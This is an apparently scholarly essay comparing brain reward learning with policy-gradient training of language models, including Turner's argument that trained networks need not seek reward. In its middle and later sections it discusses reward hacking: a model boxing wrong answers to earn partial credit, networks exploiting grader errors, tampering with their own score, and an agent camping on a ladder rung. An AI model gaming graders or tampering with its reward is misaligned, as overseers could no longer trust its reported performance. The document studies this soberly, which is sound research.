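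By the identity above, the expected total error for a goal is its true value minus the agent's estimate of that value. A mastered goal might have a true value of 0.9 and an estimate of 0.9, so its expected error is 0. An impossible goal also scores 0. A goal with a true value of 0.6 and an estimate of 0.2 scores 0.4, so the agent picks that one. Each goal has its own estimate, so switching from a mastered goal to a less certain one doesn't itself produce a negative error. Once the agent has learned to reach the new goal, that goal's expected error also falls to 0, and the agent no longer favors it.

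The main difficulty is how the agent could know that an estimate is too low. If it knew the true value was 0.6, it would presumably correct the estimate, and the error would disappear. So it needs a separate way to predict where it is likely to improve. Gershman accepts that his proposal is not yet a working algorithm.

He also worries about self-deception. An agent that treated everything as rewarding would gain nothing, because it would soon expect those rewards and its errors would fall to zero. Keeping its estimates low would work better. To discourage this, he lets the agent care partly about value itself. If w is the weight on value, the agent maximizes

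true value − (1 − w) × estimated value

This reduces the incentive to underestimate value but does not remove it. If the true value is 10 and w is 0.5, an accurate estimate gives a score of 10 − 5 = 5, while an estimate of 0 gives 10. Gershman replies that an agent that learns slowly will also obtain less reward, but this reply works only when the agent needs accurate estimates to do well.

Some human behaviour fits the proposal. People often prefer a series of payments that rises over time to one that falls, even if the rising series pays less in total. In one experiment, researchers fixed pencils to a wall, some within easy reach and others so high that children had to jump for them. Most four- and five-year-olds who had to fetch a pencil took an easy one, but those who had been invited to play tended to jump for the high ones. As Gershman says, jumping teaches children more about what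 they can do. But it is also fun, and the experiment doesn't show that the children were seeking surprises.

### Happiness and prediction errors

Gershman also cites evidence that prediction errors affect how people feel. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, asked 26 people to choose repeatedly between a guaranteed amount of money and a gamble. After every two or three choices, they rated how happy they were at that moment. Their happiness did not increase as their winnings grew.

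Their ratings depended on the guaranteed amounts they had recently accepted, what they expected from recent gambles, and how far the results differed from those expectations. The effects faded fast. For a typical participant, a £1 win five choices earlier had about 8 percent of the effect of one that had just happened. Winning nothing made people happier if they might have lost £2, and less happy if they might have won £2. The same pattern appeared in 18,420 people who played a version on their phones. FORRT's *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a preregistered study from 2021 that mostly confirmed the results.

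If dopamine carries prediction errors and prediction errors make people happy, perhaps the dopamine signal is a kind of pleasure after all.

But the participants rated their overall mood, not how much they enjoyed winning, and the two can differ. Expectations also raised happiness directly, since people felt better after choosing a promising gamble even if they never learned the result. In the brain scans, activity in the ventral striatum before a rating was related to how happy people then said they were, but Rutledge and colleagues found no significant evidence that this activity connected the errors to the happiness.

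A later experiment weakens the connection further. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020), 75 people bet on races between two cars. They could see the prize for each car, which varied at random, but had to learn from experience which car was more likely to win. This separates the error about winning from the reward prediction error, which also depends on the size of the prize. If someone believes that a car has an 80 percent chance of winning and it wins, the error about winning is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, whatever the prize.

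People's happiness followed the error in predicting whether they would win more closely than the reward prediction error, although they did consider the prizes when choosing. The monkey recordings indicate that dopamine neurons respond to how much a reward is worth, so a feeling that depends little on the prize doesn't look like a readout of those neurons' activity. However, nobody measured dopamine in this experiment.

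Drug studies test the connection more directly, with mixed results. In *The Dopamine Augmenter L-DOPA Does Not Affect Positive Mood* (Liggins, Pihl and colleagues, 2012), neither of two doses of levodopa improved healthy volunteers' mood. In *Dopaminergic Modulation of Decision Making and Subjective Well-Being*, a 2015 study that used a gambling task, levodopa did make people happier after some rewards. Rutledge Lab's *How does dopamine affect decisions and happiness?* reports that these were the small rewards, so people on the drug were about equally happy after small and large ones. The researchers speculated that the drug had made rewards of every size release similar amounts of dopamine, according to Society for Neuroscience's *High Levels of Dopamine May Lead to Increased Risk-Taking* (2015).

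These findings are compatible if dopamine affects how people react to events without setting their general mood. Dopamine may also affect what they look forward to. In *Dopamine Enhances Expectation of Pleasure in Humans*, people imagined future events while on levodopa and estimated how much pleasure the events would bring. The drug raised their estimates, which is different from raising the pleasure itself.

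Dopamine in people may not follow a simple reward prediction error either. In *A Dynamic Affective Core to bind the Contents, Context, and Value*, Kishida and Sands describe direct measurements of dopamine in the striatum of people playing an investment game. When players had bet only a small part of their money, a better result than expected could produce a weaker dopamine response or even a fall. This sounds a lot like regret, because they had missed most of the gain. But Kishida and Sands stress that dopamine alone can't explain the complexity of people's feelings.

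The happiness results also bear on whether it pays to lower one's expectations. Let a be the weight of an expectation and b the weight of an error. The happiness from a gamble with expected reward E and actual reward R is then

aE + b(R − E) = bR − (b − a)E

Rutledge and colleagues found that b was larger than a, so high expectations reduce happiness overall, but less than they would if only errors mattered. Pessimism lowers happiness while someone waits for the result and raises it when the result arrives. Apart from an overall scale, their formula is the same as Gershman's, with a/b in place of w. So someone who aimed at momentary happiness would behave partly like an error-seeker, even if they didn't care about dopamine and had never heard of prediction errors.

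### What philosophers say desire is

Timothy Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly base a theory of desire on the brain's reward system. In their book *In Praise of Desire* (2014), they argue that to desire something for its own sake is to represent it as a reward, in the technical sense that the brain's representation of it helps drive reward learning. On this view, a father wants his daughter to be healthy if the thought or sight of her being healthy contributes to his learning signal as a reward does. Pleasure and motivation are normal effects of the desire, but neither is the desire itself.

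On this theory, the father wants his daughter's health, and his dopamine learning signal doesn't make him, or anyone else, a seeker of dopamine. The signal is part of what makes it true that he wants her health, just as ink on paper is part of what makes a sentence about Paris, without the sentence being about ink. The theory also sensibly implies that people in 1400 who couldn't represent chocolate couldn't desire it, however much they would have enjoyed it.

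The theory's weak point is that it depends on the science of reward learning. If dopamine also signals errors that have nothing to do with reward, then contributing to the dopamine signal can't be enough for desire. The theory would then need another way to pick out the part of the signal that concerns reward.

Carruthers thinks people often form goals by imagining their options and noticing which ones seem good, which draws on the same brain systems as liking. But he argues that the brain can also set a goal directly, without the person expecting anything good from it. He gives the example of deciding that a game of solitaire will be his last, then finding himself playing another, although he is bored and doesn't expect to enjoy winning.

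Like Robinson and Berridge, Carruthers denies that such wanting is merely habit, since someone who wants a drug will accept any method of taking it. He thinks wanting is a goal, much like an intention, and that craving feels unpleasant because the goal is frustrated. So in his view, people can pursue an outcome for its own sake without expecting any pleasure from it. He separates wanting from liking more sharply than the evidence supports. He says that stimulating liking sites doesn't make animals eat more, but opioids in the accumbens hotspot increase both liking and wanting. Still, his argument requires only that people sometimes want things without expecting pleasure from them.

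Carruthers decided not to revise the draft after a reviewer pointed out how much it overlapped with "Addiction between compulsion and choice", a 2013 essay by Berridge and the philosopher Richard Holton. Holton and Berridge argue that cues can produce strong desires that don't respond to what a person believes is good or expects to enjoy. They think people can still use self-control to resist these desires.

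Schroeder and Arpaly would disagree with Carruthers about a goal that guides someone's plans without affecting their reward learning. Gershman mentions Bruce Masters, who set a world record by visiting 46,495 pubs. For Carruthers, Masters would want to reach the next pub if he had that goal and planned accordingly. For Schroeder and Arpaly, he desired the record for its own sake only if his brain treated it as a reward, which nobody could have learned just by watching him enter pubs.

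## What reward does in training a network, and the argument from humans

Programmers know exactly how reward changes an artificial network, because they wrote the learning rule. Nobody knows this much about how reward changes the brain, where even the role of dopamine is disputed. Knowing the rule doesn't settle what a trained network pursues, but it does exclude some common ideas about it.

### The policy-gradient update

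A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, writes its answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and these probabilities make up its policy. The network first learns to predict text people have written. In policy-gradient training, it then answers questions, a grader scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output.

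A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, samples several answers to the same question and compares each score with the group's average. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive it from older policy-gradient methods. Leaving aside some refinements that limit the size of each change, every answer adjusts the weights like this:

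θ ← θ + α(r − r̄)∇log π(y | x)

- **θ** (theta) stands for the network's weights.
- **x** is the question, and **y** is an answer the network produced.
- **π(y | x)** is the probability the network gave to that answer.
- **∇log π(y | x)** is the direction in which to change the weights to make that answer more likely.
- **r** is the answer's score, and **r̄** is the average score of the group.
- **α** is the learning rate, as before.

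The algorithm makes an answer more likely if it scored above average and less likely if it scored below. The further the score is from the average, the bigger the change. Reward enters only as a multiplier, so the algorithm works the same way whatever the scores measure. Researchers can run it on random scores, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) explains.

### Four sampled answers

Suppose a network answers a maths question four times. Two answers are right and score 1, and two are wrong and score 0. The average is 0.5, so r − r̄ is 0.5 for each right answer and −0.5 for each wrong one.

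Suppose a toy network has a single weight, θ, and answers correctly with probability 1 / (1 + e^−θ), which is 50 percent when θ is 0. The direction term there is 0.5 for a right answer and −0.5 for a wrong one. Each right answer therefore contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and each wrong one (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25. If the learning rate is 1 and the algorithm averages the four contributions, θ rises to 0.25 and the probability of a right answer to about 56 percent.

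Other results give different multipliers:

| Right answers out of four | Average score | r − r̄ for a right answer | r − r̄ for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | – |

If all four answers score 1, or all four score 0, every multiplier is 0 and the question doesn't change the network. As Mishra and colleagues point out, the network learns only from questions that it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

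Similarly, when a monkey receives juice it fully expected, its brain signals no prediction error, and there is nothing to learn. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) notes that when scores are 1 and 0, the group average is the network's current success rate on that question. The average therefore serves as an expectation.

Adding the same amount to every score also makes no difference. If a right answer scored 10 and a wrong one 9, instead of 1 and 0, the average would be 9.5 and the multipliers would still be 0.5 and −0.5. This would be odd if the score were something the network enjoyed, since the network would learn exactly the same thing from receiving 9 for every failure as from receiving 0.

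### Where the parallel with dopamine ends

The multiplier r − r̄ is close to a prediction error, but it covers the whole answer, while δ is the error at a single step. Without discounting, the step-by-step errors add up to the total reward minus the initial expectation, as in the sum that compared error-seekers with reward-seekers. Mishra and colleagues derive the same quantity, with the group average in place of the initial expectation. The algorithm applies this single total equally to every token in the answer, so if one clever step in the middle made the answer correct, it also strengthens the pointless remarks before that step. A dopamine burst, by contrast, comes at a particular moment. Some other methods train a second network to estimate value as the answer unfolds, which brings them closer to the brain.

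The average is also not something the network has to expect. The algorithm calculates it from the scores once the answers are finished.

A more important difference is that dopamine acts on an animal straight away. Amphetamine in the accumbens made rats press harder as soon as a sugar cue appeared, before they could have learned anything new. A high score can't have this kind of effect on the network, because the answer is already complete when the grader scores it. The score can affect only later answers, by changing the network's weights. Once the network is in use, there is usually no grader or score.

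Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022) illustrates this by comparing training a network to telling 100 dogs to sit, breeding from those that do and killing the rest. After enough generations the dogs sit on command, although none of them ever got a biscuit for it. Ringer thinks this comparison is closer than the one people tend to imagine, in which a dog gets a biscuit for sitting.

The comparison shows that the network need not receive anything, but it overstates how similar breeding and training are. Breeders choose among chance variations, whereas a policy-gradient algorithm calculates which way to change each weight in one network. There are also exceptions to the rule that networks never see their reward. A programmer can supply past rewards as an input, and a developer can have a model write many answers and use a grader to pick the best one for the user.

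So in ordinary policy-gradient training, the score plays part of the teaching role that many researchers attribute to dopamine, but none of the motivating role. If a network has anything like wanting, it must come from the network's trained weights.

### Turner's argument

People who train networks often describe them as pursuing the score. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a model that can't yet solve its problems but can earn some reward by putting its answer in a box, as the grader requires. The model soon boxes every answer, but the answers stay wrong. The guide calls this the reward "the model will chase".

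The update explains this without assuming that the network seeks reward. Suppose a wrong answer scores 0.2 if it is boxed and 0 if it isn't. If the network gives four wrong answers and boxes two of them, the average score is 0.1, and the algorithm makes boxed answers more likely because they score above average. It can't make correct answers more likely, since none has appeared.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, builds a general argument on this distinction. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. This definition concerns choices, so such an agent needn't have any explicit idea of reward. Turner expects that policy-gradient training will not produce agents whose main aim is reward. His reasoning has five steps:

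1. Reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. It doesn't automatically produce thoughts about reward.
2. Early in training, the thoughts behind a rewarded action are mostly about the task. A robot that puts rubbish in a bin is keeping track of the rubbish, not of the button its trainer presses to reward it.
3. Training therefore builds up aims related to the task first. The most direct way for an agent to become a reward optimizer is for thoughts about reward to be guiding its actions already.
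4. Once an agent has such aims and understands its training, it has a reason to leave the button alone. Pressing it would train the agent to press it again, and less rubbish would reach the bin.
5. The agent is unlikely to end up seeking reward by trying everything, because an agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself.

Turner concludes that reward might become a secondary aim but probably not the main one. He also argues that the scores should be read as a schedule for strengthening some behaviours and weakening others, not as a statement of how good each outcome is.

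The first step follows from the update rule only when worded this carefully. Turner originally wrote that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, but corrected this later in 2022 because it isn't true of policy-gradient methods in general. The correction leaves a gap in the third step. If an update can create new ways of choosing an action, it might also create thoughts about reward that weren't there before. Turner suggests that updates more easily build on what a network already has, much as someone who already runs from wolves can learn from one frightening bear to run from all large furry animals. That is plausible, but it only makes the third step likely.

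In the fifth step, Turner answers a mathematical argument. Theorists have proved that, for some algorithms, a learner will eventually find the policy with the most reward, but their proofs assume that the learner explores thoroughly. Turner says that if the proofs applied to people, everyone would eventually seek out an extremely rewarding drug, even one on the other side of the world. People can decide not to try the drug, so the proofs don't apply to them.

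The fourth step is more contentious. Suppose training has shaped an agent to collect raspberries, each worth a reward of 1, and it learns of a blueberry worth 100. Turner thinks it might avoid the blueberry, because eating it would change its tastes and leave it with fewer raspberries. Jacob Cannell, commenting on the essay, replied that an agent clever enough to foresee this would also foresee the larger reward, and would eat the blueberry. But an agent can predict a reward without being moved by the prediction, just as someone can believe that heroin would be intensely rewarding and stay away for that reason. Cannell's reply works only if the agent already chooses by predicted reward, while Turner's argument requires an agent that understands its own training and can steer it, which the networks of 2022 mostly couldn't do.

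### Whether training selects for reward-seeking

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a more serious objection in the same discussion. A network that understands the world well will tend to get more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by just trying to complete the task. Training favours whatever gets more reward, so over time it should favour choosing by expected reward.

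Turner had anticipated this. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their aim. Selecting for one thing also selects for everything correlated with it. If a robot gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours seeking red objects as much as seeking the goal or the reward.

Ringer describes a case in which researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. When they moved the coin to the left, the agent still ran to the right. Nothing in its training had distinguished getting the coin from going right.

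This reply works only while the alternatives earn the same reward. When the tasks change, red objects and right-hand ends can stop coinciding with reward, and a network that pursues them will then score lower than one that pursues reward itself. Suppose a grader has recorded the wrong answer for five of 100 problems. A network that solves every problem correctly scores 95, while one that works out the recorded answers and gives those scores 100. Graders nearly always contain mistakes, so training will often give reward-seeking a small advantage.

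But a small advantage may not be enough. On those five problems, the algorithm can strengthen the recorded answer only if the network sometimes produces it. The network could also learn the five wrong answers one by one, or learn a few tricks that work on this grader, without considering what will be rewarded. Byrnes adds that other features of training, such as a built-in bias toward simpler solutions, might favour a policy that gets slightly less reward.

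Christiano's objection therefore shows that training puts pressure on a network to seek reward, but not that the network will end up seeking it. The pressure should be greater when graders often make mistakes that the network can predict, and when the tasks vary so much that no fixed set of tricks covers them.

Christiano also rejects the comparison with people. He doubts that learning from reward explains everything people care about, and gives the fear of death and the desire for one's children to succeed as examples of what it may not explain. If evolution built in some of these concerns more directly, they are weak evidence about what reward alone would produce.

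### Agents that plan

Turner limited his claim to methods that train a policy directly, without a built-in planner. Planning agents look like an exception, because many of them predict how much reward each course of action will bring and choose the one with the highest prediction.

Such an agent consults its own estimate of reward, however, and the estimate can be wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a related mistake in an agent whose rewards came from a learned model. To finish a level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent had to climb a ladder and collect a key. The learned model rewarded states that usually came before success, so it treated value as primary reward. The agent stayed on the top rung of the ladder indefinitely because standing there earned reward repeatedly, while finishing the level would have earned it once.

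In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes imagines a planner as an agent that plans according to its desires and a "little demon" that edits those desires. Only the demon has access to the reward. If the agent gives some outcome 10 points of desire and the reward turns out to be −5, the demon lowers the desirability of whatever the agent was thinking about. Together they tend to collect more reward over time, but the agent itself wants candy, friendship or whatever else the demon has made desirable.

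Such an agent could come to desire the reward signal itself, if it happened to be thinking about the signal when an unexpected reward arrived. Byrnes thinks this is made less likely by blocking, the effect that kept the rats from learning about a sound when a light already predicted their food. A child learns early that candy predicts a certain reward. Years later she learns that some activity in her brain predicts it too. By then candy already predicts the reward, so there is no prediction error to make the brain activity desirable.

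A board game program that searches far enough ahead reaches finished games, which the rules score as won or lost, so errors in its estimates of the reward stop mattering. It then makes sense to describe the program as optimizing the reward. Few situations outside games allow such a search.

The line between planning networks and other networks isn't firm either, because a simple training method can produce a network that does something more sophisticated. Suppose a network learns to choose between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. If the reward moves to the right lever after training, a network without memory will keep choosing the left. But a network that receives its past rewards as an input, and that saw many such switches in training, can change levers after a few failures with no change to its weights. This network responds to reward while it is in use, so restricting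 the claim to policy-gradient training doesn't rule out reward affecting the trained network's choices.

People plan too, which affects how much Turner can learn from them. Someone who avoids heroin because she foresees what it would do to her isn't a good model for a policy without foresight, though she may be a better model for an agent of the kind Byrnes describes.

### What language models already know

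Turner has since withdrawn one part of his argument. He had assumed that an agent would not yet have learned about reward early in training, so it would form aims related to the task before it could form an aim of getting reward. This might be true of a robot starting from nothing, but a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about reward, training and AI systems that cheat their graders before any reinforcement learning begins. In 2022 Turner noted that he hadn't yet analysed what starting from a language model would change.

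The correction undermines his second step. Suppose two of the four answers to a programming question begin by considering what the grader will check, and both score 1. The algorithm makes everything in those two answers more likely, including the thoughts about the grader, even if those thoughts didn't help. Over many questions, though, it strengthens such thoughts only if they tend to accompany success.

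Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, partly because a model that has read many stories about clever AI systems seeking reward might come to behave like them. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce reward optimization spontaneously, and he still holds that training a system with reward doesn't by definition make it seek reward.

That more modest claim seems right, and it doesn't depend on what a model knows. Researchers need experiments to find out how likely reward-seeking is in practice, and OpenAI is among those trying to measure it.

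### The argument from humans

People are the most familiar example of learners shaped by reward, and writers have used them to support opposite predictions. The reassuring version goes like this:

1. Reward trains people.
2. People mostly do not pursue reward.
3. Reward trains networks in a similar way.
4. So networks will mostly not pursue reward.

Turner similarly argues that people usually don't want to stimulate their own reward systems because they have learned to care about things such as dogs. Researchers call such self-stimulation wireheading, after the wires in Olds and Milner's rats.

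The alarming version replaces the second premise with the claim that people do pursue reward, and concludes that networks will too. The Next Web (2021) compares an AI that cheats at its task to the stereotype of a drug addict, who uses drugs to get pleasure directly instead of working toward real goals. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) discusses a theoretical agent with access to a "delusion box", which lets it increase the reward it observes. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had shown that reinforcement learning agents would choose to use the box, and Hibbard calls this a precise analogy to a rat pressing a bar for electric current.

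Both versions of the argument are valid only if "reward" means the same thing throughout. If it means pleasure in the second premise and a grader's score in the third, the conclusion doesn't follow. The table shows what happens when we replace the word with a single sense throughout.

| Sense | Does it train people? | Do people pursue it? | Does it train networks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary reward (r) | Yes, by assumption | Rarely, if ever, as such | Yes, as the score |
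| Prediction error (δ) | Yes, on the standard theory | Little evidence that they do | Roughly, as the score minus the average |
| Liking, including felt pleasure | Perhaps, as an input to learning | Often, when they can feel it | Nothing in the update corresponds to it |
| Wanting | Not by itself | It moves them, but they don't usually seek it | Nothing in the update corresponds to it |

**Primary reward.** The reassuring version still makes sense on this reading, and its premises are fairly plausible. Its weakness is the word "similar". The few people who have heard of r learned about it as adults, long after they had come to care about other things, whereas a language model learns about reward before it receives any. So the human example might be a good guide to a robot that starts from nothing but a poor guide to a language model. The alarming version also still makes sense, but its second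 premise is probably false.

The results are much the same for prediction error, although there is less evidence about people. People who sought prediction errors would often make the same choices as people who sought reward, so everyday behaviour can't show that people don't seek errors. Seeking errors would be a strange goal for a network. Mishra and colleagues prove that the multipliers in a group always add up to zero, so a network that wanted all its answers to beat the average could never succeed.

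**Liking and pleasure.** If reward means pleasure, the alarming version is persuasive because people do seek felt pleasure. Turner accepts that they usually do to some extent, though he says he doesn't know how pleasure relates to prediction error. But the argument then applies to networks only if they learn from pleasure, and the update contains only a score. The argument therefore reaches its conclusion only by switching from pleasure to r. The reassuring version fails for a different reason, which is that it's hard to maintain that people mostly don't pursue pleasure.

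Byrnes thinks nearly everyone has a weak drive to feel good, other things being equal, but almost nobody cares only about that. He adds that the relationship between feelings of pleasure and the brain's learning signal is complicated, so even this weak drive may not be a drive for reward in the sense that applies to networks.

Addiction is the most common example in the alarming version, and it may be mostly a matter of wanting. If Robinson and Berridge are right, people with an addiction can be drawn to a drug they no longer enjoy much, so The Next Web's comparison is already mistaken about human addiction. The drug's pull comes from dopamine's immediate effect on motivation, and a score has no such effect on a network.

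Rats that press a bar to receive electrical brain stimulation don't support the argument, because they may not be pursuing reward either. The theoretical agents in Hibbard's comparison choose the delusion box because their designers defined them as maximizing the reward they observe. Their choice shows what a reward-seeker would do with such a box, but not whether policy-gradient training produces reward-seekers.

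One version of the drug argument still holds. Cocaine raises dopamine directly, so it may strengthen whatever someone did to get it, whether or not they were seeking reward. Similarly, if a network happened to find a way of raising its own score directly during training, the algorithm would make that action more likely. This version uses "reward" only to mean a learning signal, but it supports a narrower conclusion, that a network may learn to tamper with its score if it gets the chance to try. Turner accepts this, and recommends keeping the reward button away from an AI until the AI can understand what pressing it would do, just as parents should keep cocaine away from a baby.

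We can also repair the pleasure argument by leaving out pleasure. People can notice some of the things that accompany their learning signals, and they often come to pursue them. Networks can also notice such things, for example a user's thanks or a message saying that a program has passed its tests, and might come to pursue them even if they never see a score. This version of the argument uses its terms consistently, but it predicts that networks will pursue signs of success, which is reward-seeking only if they do so because they believe it will lead to reward.

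In a 2026 talk, de Font Reaulx proposed another account of what people pursue, in which reward signals are evidence about a more basic kind of value, and minds represent that value as their goal. On this view, a person who enjoys a meal takes the enjoyment as a sign that the meal was good, and tries to get more of what was good. If that is correct, people pursue the value their reward signals are evidence about, rather than the signals themselves. The same would be true of a network only if it represented such a value, and the policy-gradient update can work without one.

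## Value, prediction-error and pleasure-like signals inside networks

In ordinary policy-gradient training, the network does not receive the score as input. A trained network might still compute something similar, since an estimate of how well an answer is going could help it produce a better one. Researchers have looked inside language models for counterparts of the brain's learning signals, and more recently of wanting and liking.

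### Value neurons

For each token a language model processes, each layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked in these lists for an estimate of value, V, which here means the probability that the model will reach the right answer. They call each position in the list a neuron.

Xu and colleagues trained a probe, a small separate network that takes the hidden state from one layer and predicts whether the answer will score 1 or 0. They then ranked the neurons by how heavily the probe relied on them and discarded the lowest-ranked. The probe predicted about as well from less than 1 percent of the neurons as from all of them. They called the remaining neurons value neurons.

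The probe's predictions were only moderately accurate before the model began its answer. Across four models and two sets of questions, it gave a question the model went on to get right a higher value than one it got wrong 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Question length alone achieved 62 percent, so the probe may have been detecting little more than how hard a question looked. On another set of maths problems, the figure was mostly above 80 percent by the end of an answer.

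To test whether the model needs these neurons, the researchers set the top 1 percent of them to zero in one layer at a time. The model normally solved 75.2 percent of the maths problems.

| Layer | Accuracy without the value neurons (%) | Accuracy without as many random neurons (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0 | 77.0 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 73.4 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 73.8 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 74.4 |
| Average | 20.3 | 74.6 |

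Removing neurons that a similar probe had used to predict the next token did no harm either. In layer 2, removing the value neurons lowered accuracy by 16 to 40 points on three reasoning tests but changed it by less than four points on two tests of factual recall. Xu and colleagues suggest the neurons might be specifically related to reward. But general damage might produce the same pattern, because a maths solution takes many steps and one slip can ruin it, while a factual answer can be a few words long.

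The researchers call these experiments preliminary and name two possible confounds. Probes trained on different sets of answers might not select the same neurons. The value neurons may also overlap with neurons whose activity is unusually large, and setting those to zero could disrupt the network whatever they represent. In layer 2, disabling four other kinds of unusually active or influential component lowered the score on the same maths test by at most 9.4 points. This makes the second confound less worrying but doesn't rule it out.

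Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to have created the value neurons. When the researchers repeated the search in the model from before that training, the overlap implied that roughly 44 percent of the top 1 percent of neurons were the same, compared with about 1 percent expected by chance.

### Dopamine neurons

Xu and colleagues also looked for the reward prediction error, δ. They divided each answer into paragraphs, had the model complete the answer several times from each paragraph break, and used the share of correct completions as an estimate of V. If 3 of 10 completions are correct when they start just before a paragraph and 8 of 10 are correct when they start just after it, the paragraph has raised V from 0.3 to 0.8, and δ is 0.5 (ignoring discounting).

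A second probe learned to predict these errors from the model's average activity during each paragraph. It again needed only a small fraction of the neurons, which the researchers named dopamine neurons. In their examples, the activity of one such neuron jumped when the model found a crucial step and dropped when it made a mistake.

The correlation between predicted and actual errors was fairly weak overall. In one model it averaged 0.28 across layers, even though the researchers had left out every paragraph that changed V by 0.3 or less. Still, using the probe to choose among four candidates for each step gave an average accuracy of 72.3 percent across three models, compared with 66.1 percent for choosing at random.

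Xu and colleagues did not report removing the dopamine neurons themselves, so it isn't clear that the model uses them. A neuron might just respond to phrases that often accompany a breakthrough or a mistake, and its activity would still be informative to the probe.

An earlier study did test whether a model uses such a signal. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 70B a simple text game. The model first chose left or right, which earned no reward but determined which of two situations came next. A second choice then brought a reward. To do well, the model had to value the first choice for what it led to. It often learned the best strategy from the record of earlier rounds in its prompt, with no change to its weights.

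The researchers separated the model's activity into simpler components and found one that rose and fell with the temporal-difference error (a correlation of 0.58). Switching it off made the model play worse and choose less like a temporal-difference learner. Switching off a component unrelated to the error did not make the model's choices less like that learner's.

The model had learned to predict text, not to collect reward, so a network can develop something like δ without reinforcement learning. Similar components appeared when the model predicted a sequence of items that involved no reward. This resembles the finding that rats' dopamine neurons respond to neutral cues that appear out of order.

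### Why an estimate is not a motive

A network could contain an accurate estimate of its own success without choosing actions to raise that estimate, just as a bookmaker can estimate a horse's chances accurately without caring whether it wins. The estimate might just help the network decide when to check its work. Removing the value neurons shows at most that the model needs them for reasoning, not that they make it pursue anything. A more informative test would raise or lower the estimate artificially and check whether the model stuck with a line of reasoning or abandoned it.

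The dopamine neurons are also not a teaching signal, as dopamine may be in the brain, because the model's weights stay fixed while it generates text. During training, the algorithm calculates the update from the grader's scores and doesn't need a signal from these neurons. Demircan and colleagues' component comes closer because it affects later choices in the same game, but it makes no lasting change to the weights. Xu and colleagues say that the names they use describe an analogy in computational role and don't establish a biological correspondence.

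### Wanting: reported motivation and choice

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, asked five models to rate their motivation for about 1,300 tasks from 0 to 100. The models gave low ratings to tasks such as counting to a billion and higher ones to tasks such as explaining code. They gave similar ratings when asked again.

The ratings also predicted what the models did in separate sessions. When offered two tasks, a model was more likely to choose the one it had rated higher. When it made the same choice twice, the chosen task's rating was on average about 12 points higher than the other task's. Another language model judged the finished work, and the ratings correlated with its judgments of quality (0.33 to 0.41, depending on how the researchers asked about motivation) and of apparent effort (0.31 to 0.44).

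Something other than motivation could also explain these correlations. A task that a model can't or won't do will get both a low rating and a poor result. The tasks included physical actions and requests that raised legal or ethical problems, and the models' explanations for some low ratings included words such as "illegal" and "unethical".

The researchers also tried to change the models' motivation by adding a sentence or two before the task. Offering a $1,000 reward raised the ratings and made the models choose the task more often, but neither this nor other encouragement reliably improved their work. Telling them that the task was futile lowered the ratings, the effort and the quality. But that message included the words "there is no point in trying hard", so a model that tried less may simply have been following instructions.

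The models may partly be repeating what people say about motivation. Their ratings correlated with people's guesses about what would motivate a typical human (0.47), and slightly less strongly with guesses about what would motivate an AI (0.39). For example, they reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter.

Nahum and colleagues studied only behaviour and do not claim to have found an internal state. In models, as in people, ratings and stated choices are more direct evidence about desire than about wanting. To find a counterpart of wanting, researchers would have to change the model's internal activity.

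*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026), a review of research on pleasure-like states in language models, describes how Gilg and colleagues found a pattern of activity that tracked how much a model preferred each task. Adding this pattern to the model's hidden states while it ran, a technique called steering, could make the model choose a task it would otherwise have turned down. Amphetamine in a rat's accumbens has a loosely similar effect.

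But when Gilg and colleagues removed the pattern, the model's ordinary choices hardly changed, whereas rats without dopamine stop seeking food. Steering also had no detectable effect in a larger model. The pattern can therefore influence choices in at least one model, but it is at most part of what normally produces them.

### Where pleasure would be

A counterpart to liking is harder even to define. In *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, Tomasik (2014) suggests that liking might correspond to a reinforcement learner's reward r, learning to its prediction error δ, and wanting to its inclinations to act. He reasons that most of the pleasure of a reward comes from consuming it, not from predicting it.

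This fits the regular customer at the pizzeria but is much harder to apply to a network in policy-gradient training. If r were pleasure, raising every score equally would make training more pleasant without changing what the network learned.

The philosopher Patrick Butlin raises a more basic objection in a talk, *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*. The reward comes only after a simple network has processed an input, so it can't give the network a valenced experience of that input, meaning one that feels good or bad. This argument seems right for ordinary training, but it doesn't rule out a network evaluating things on its own while it runs.

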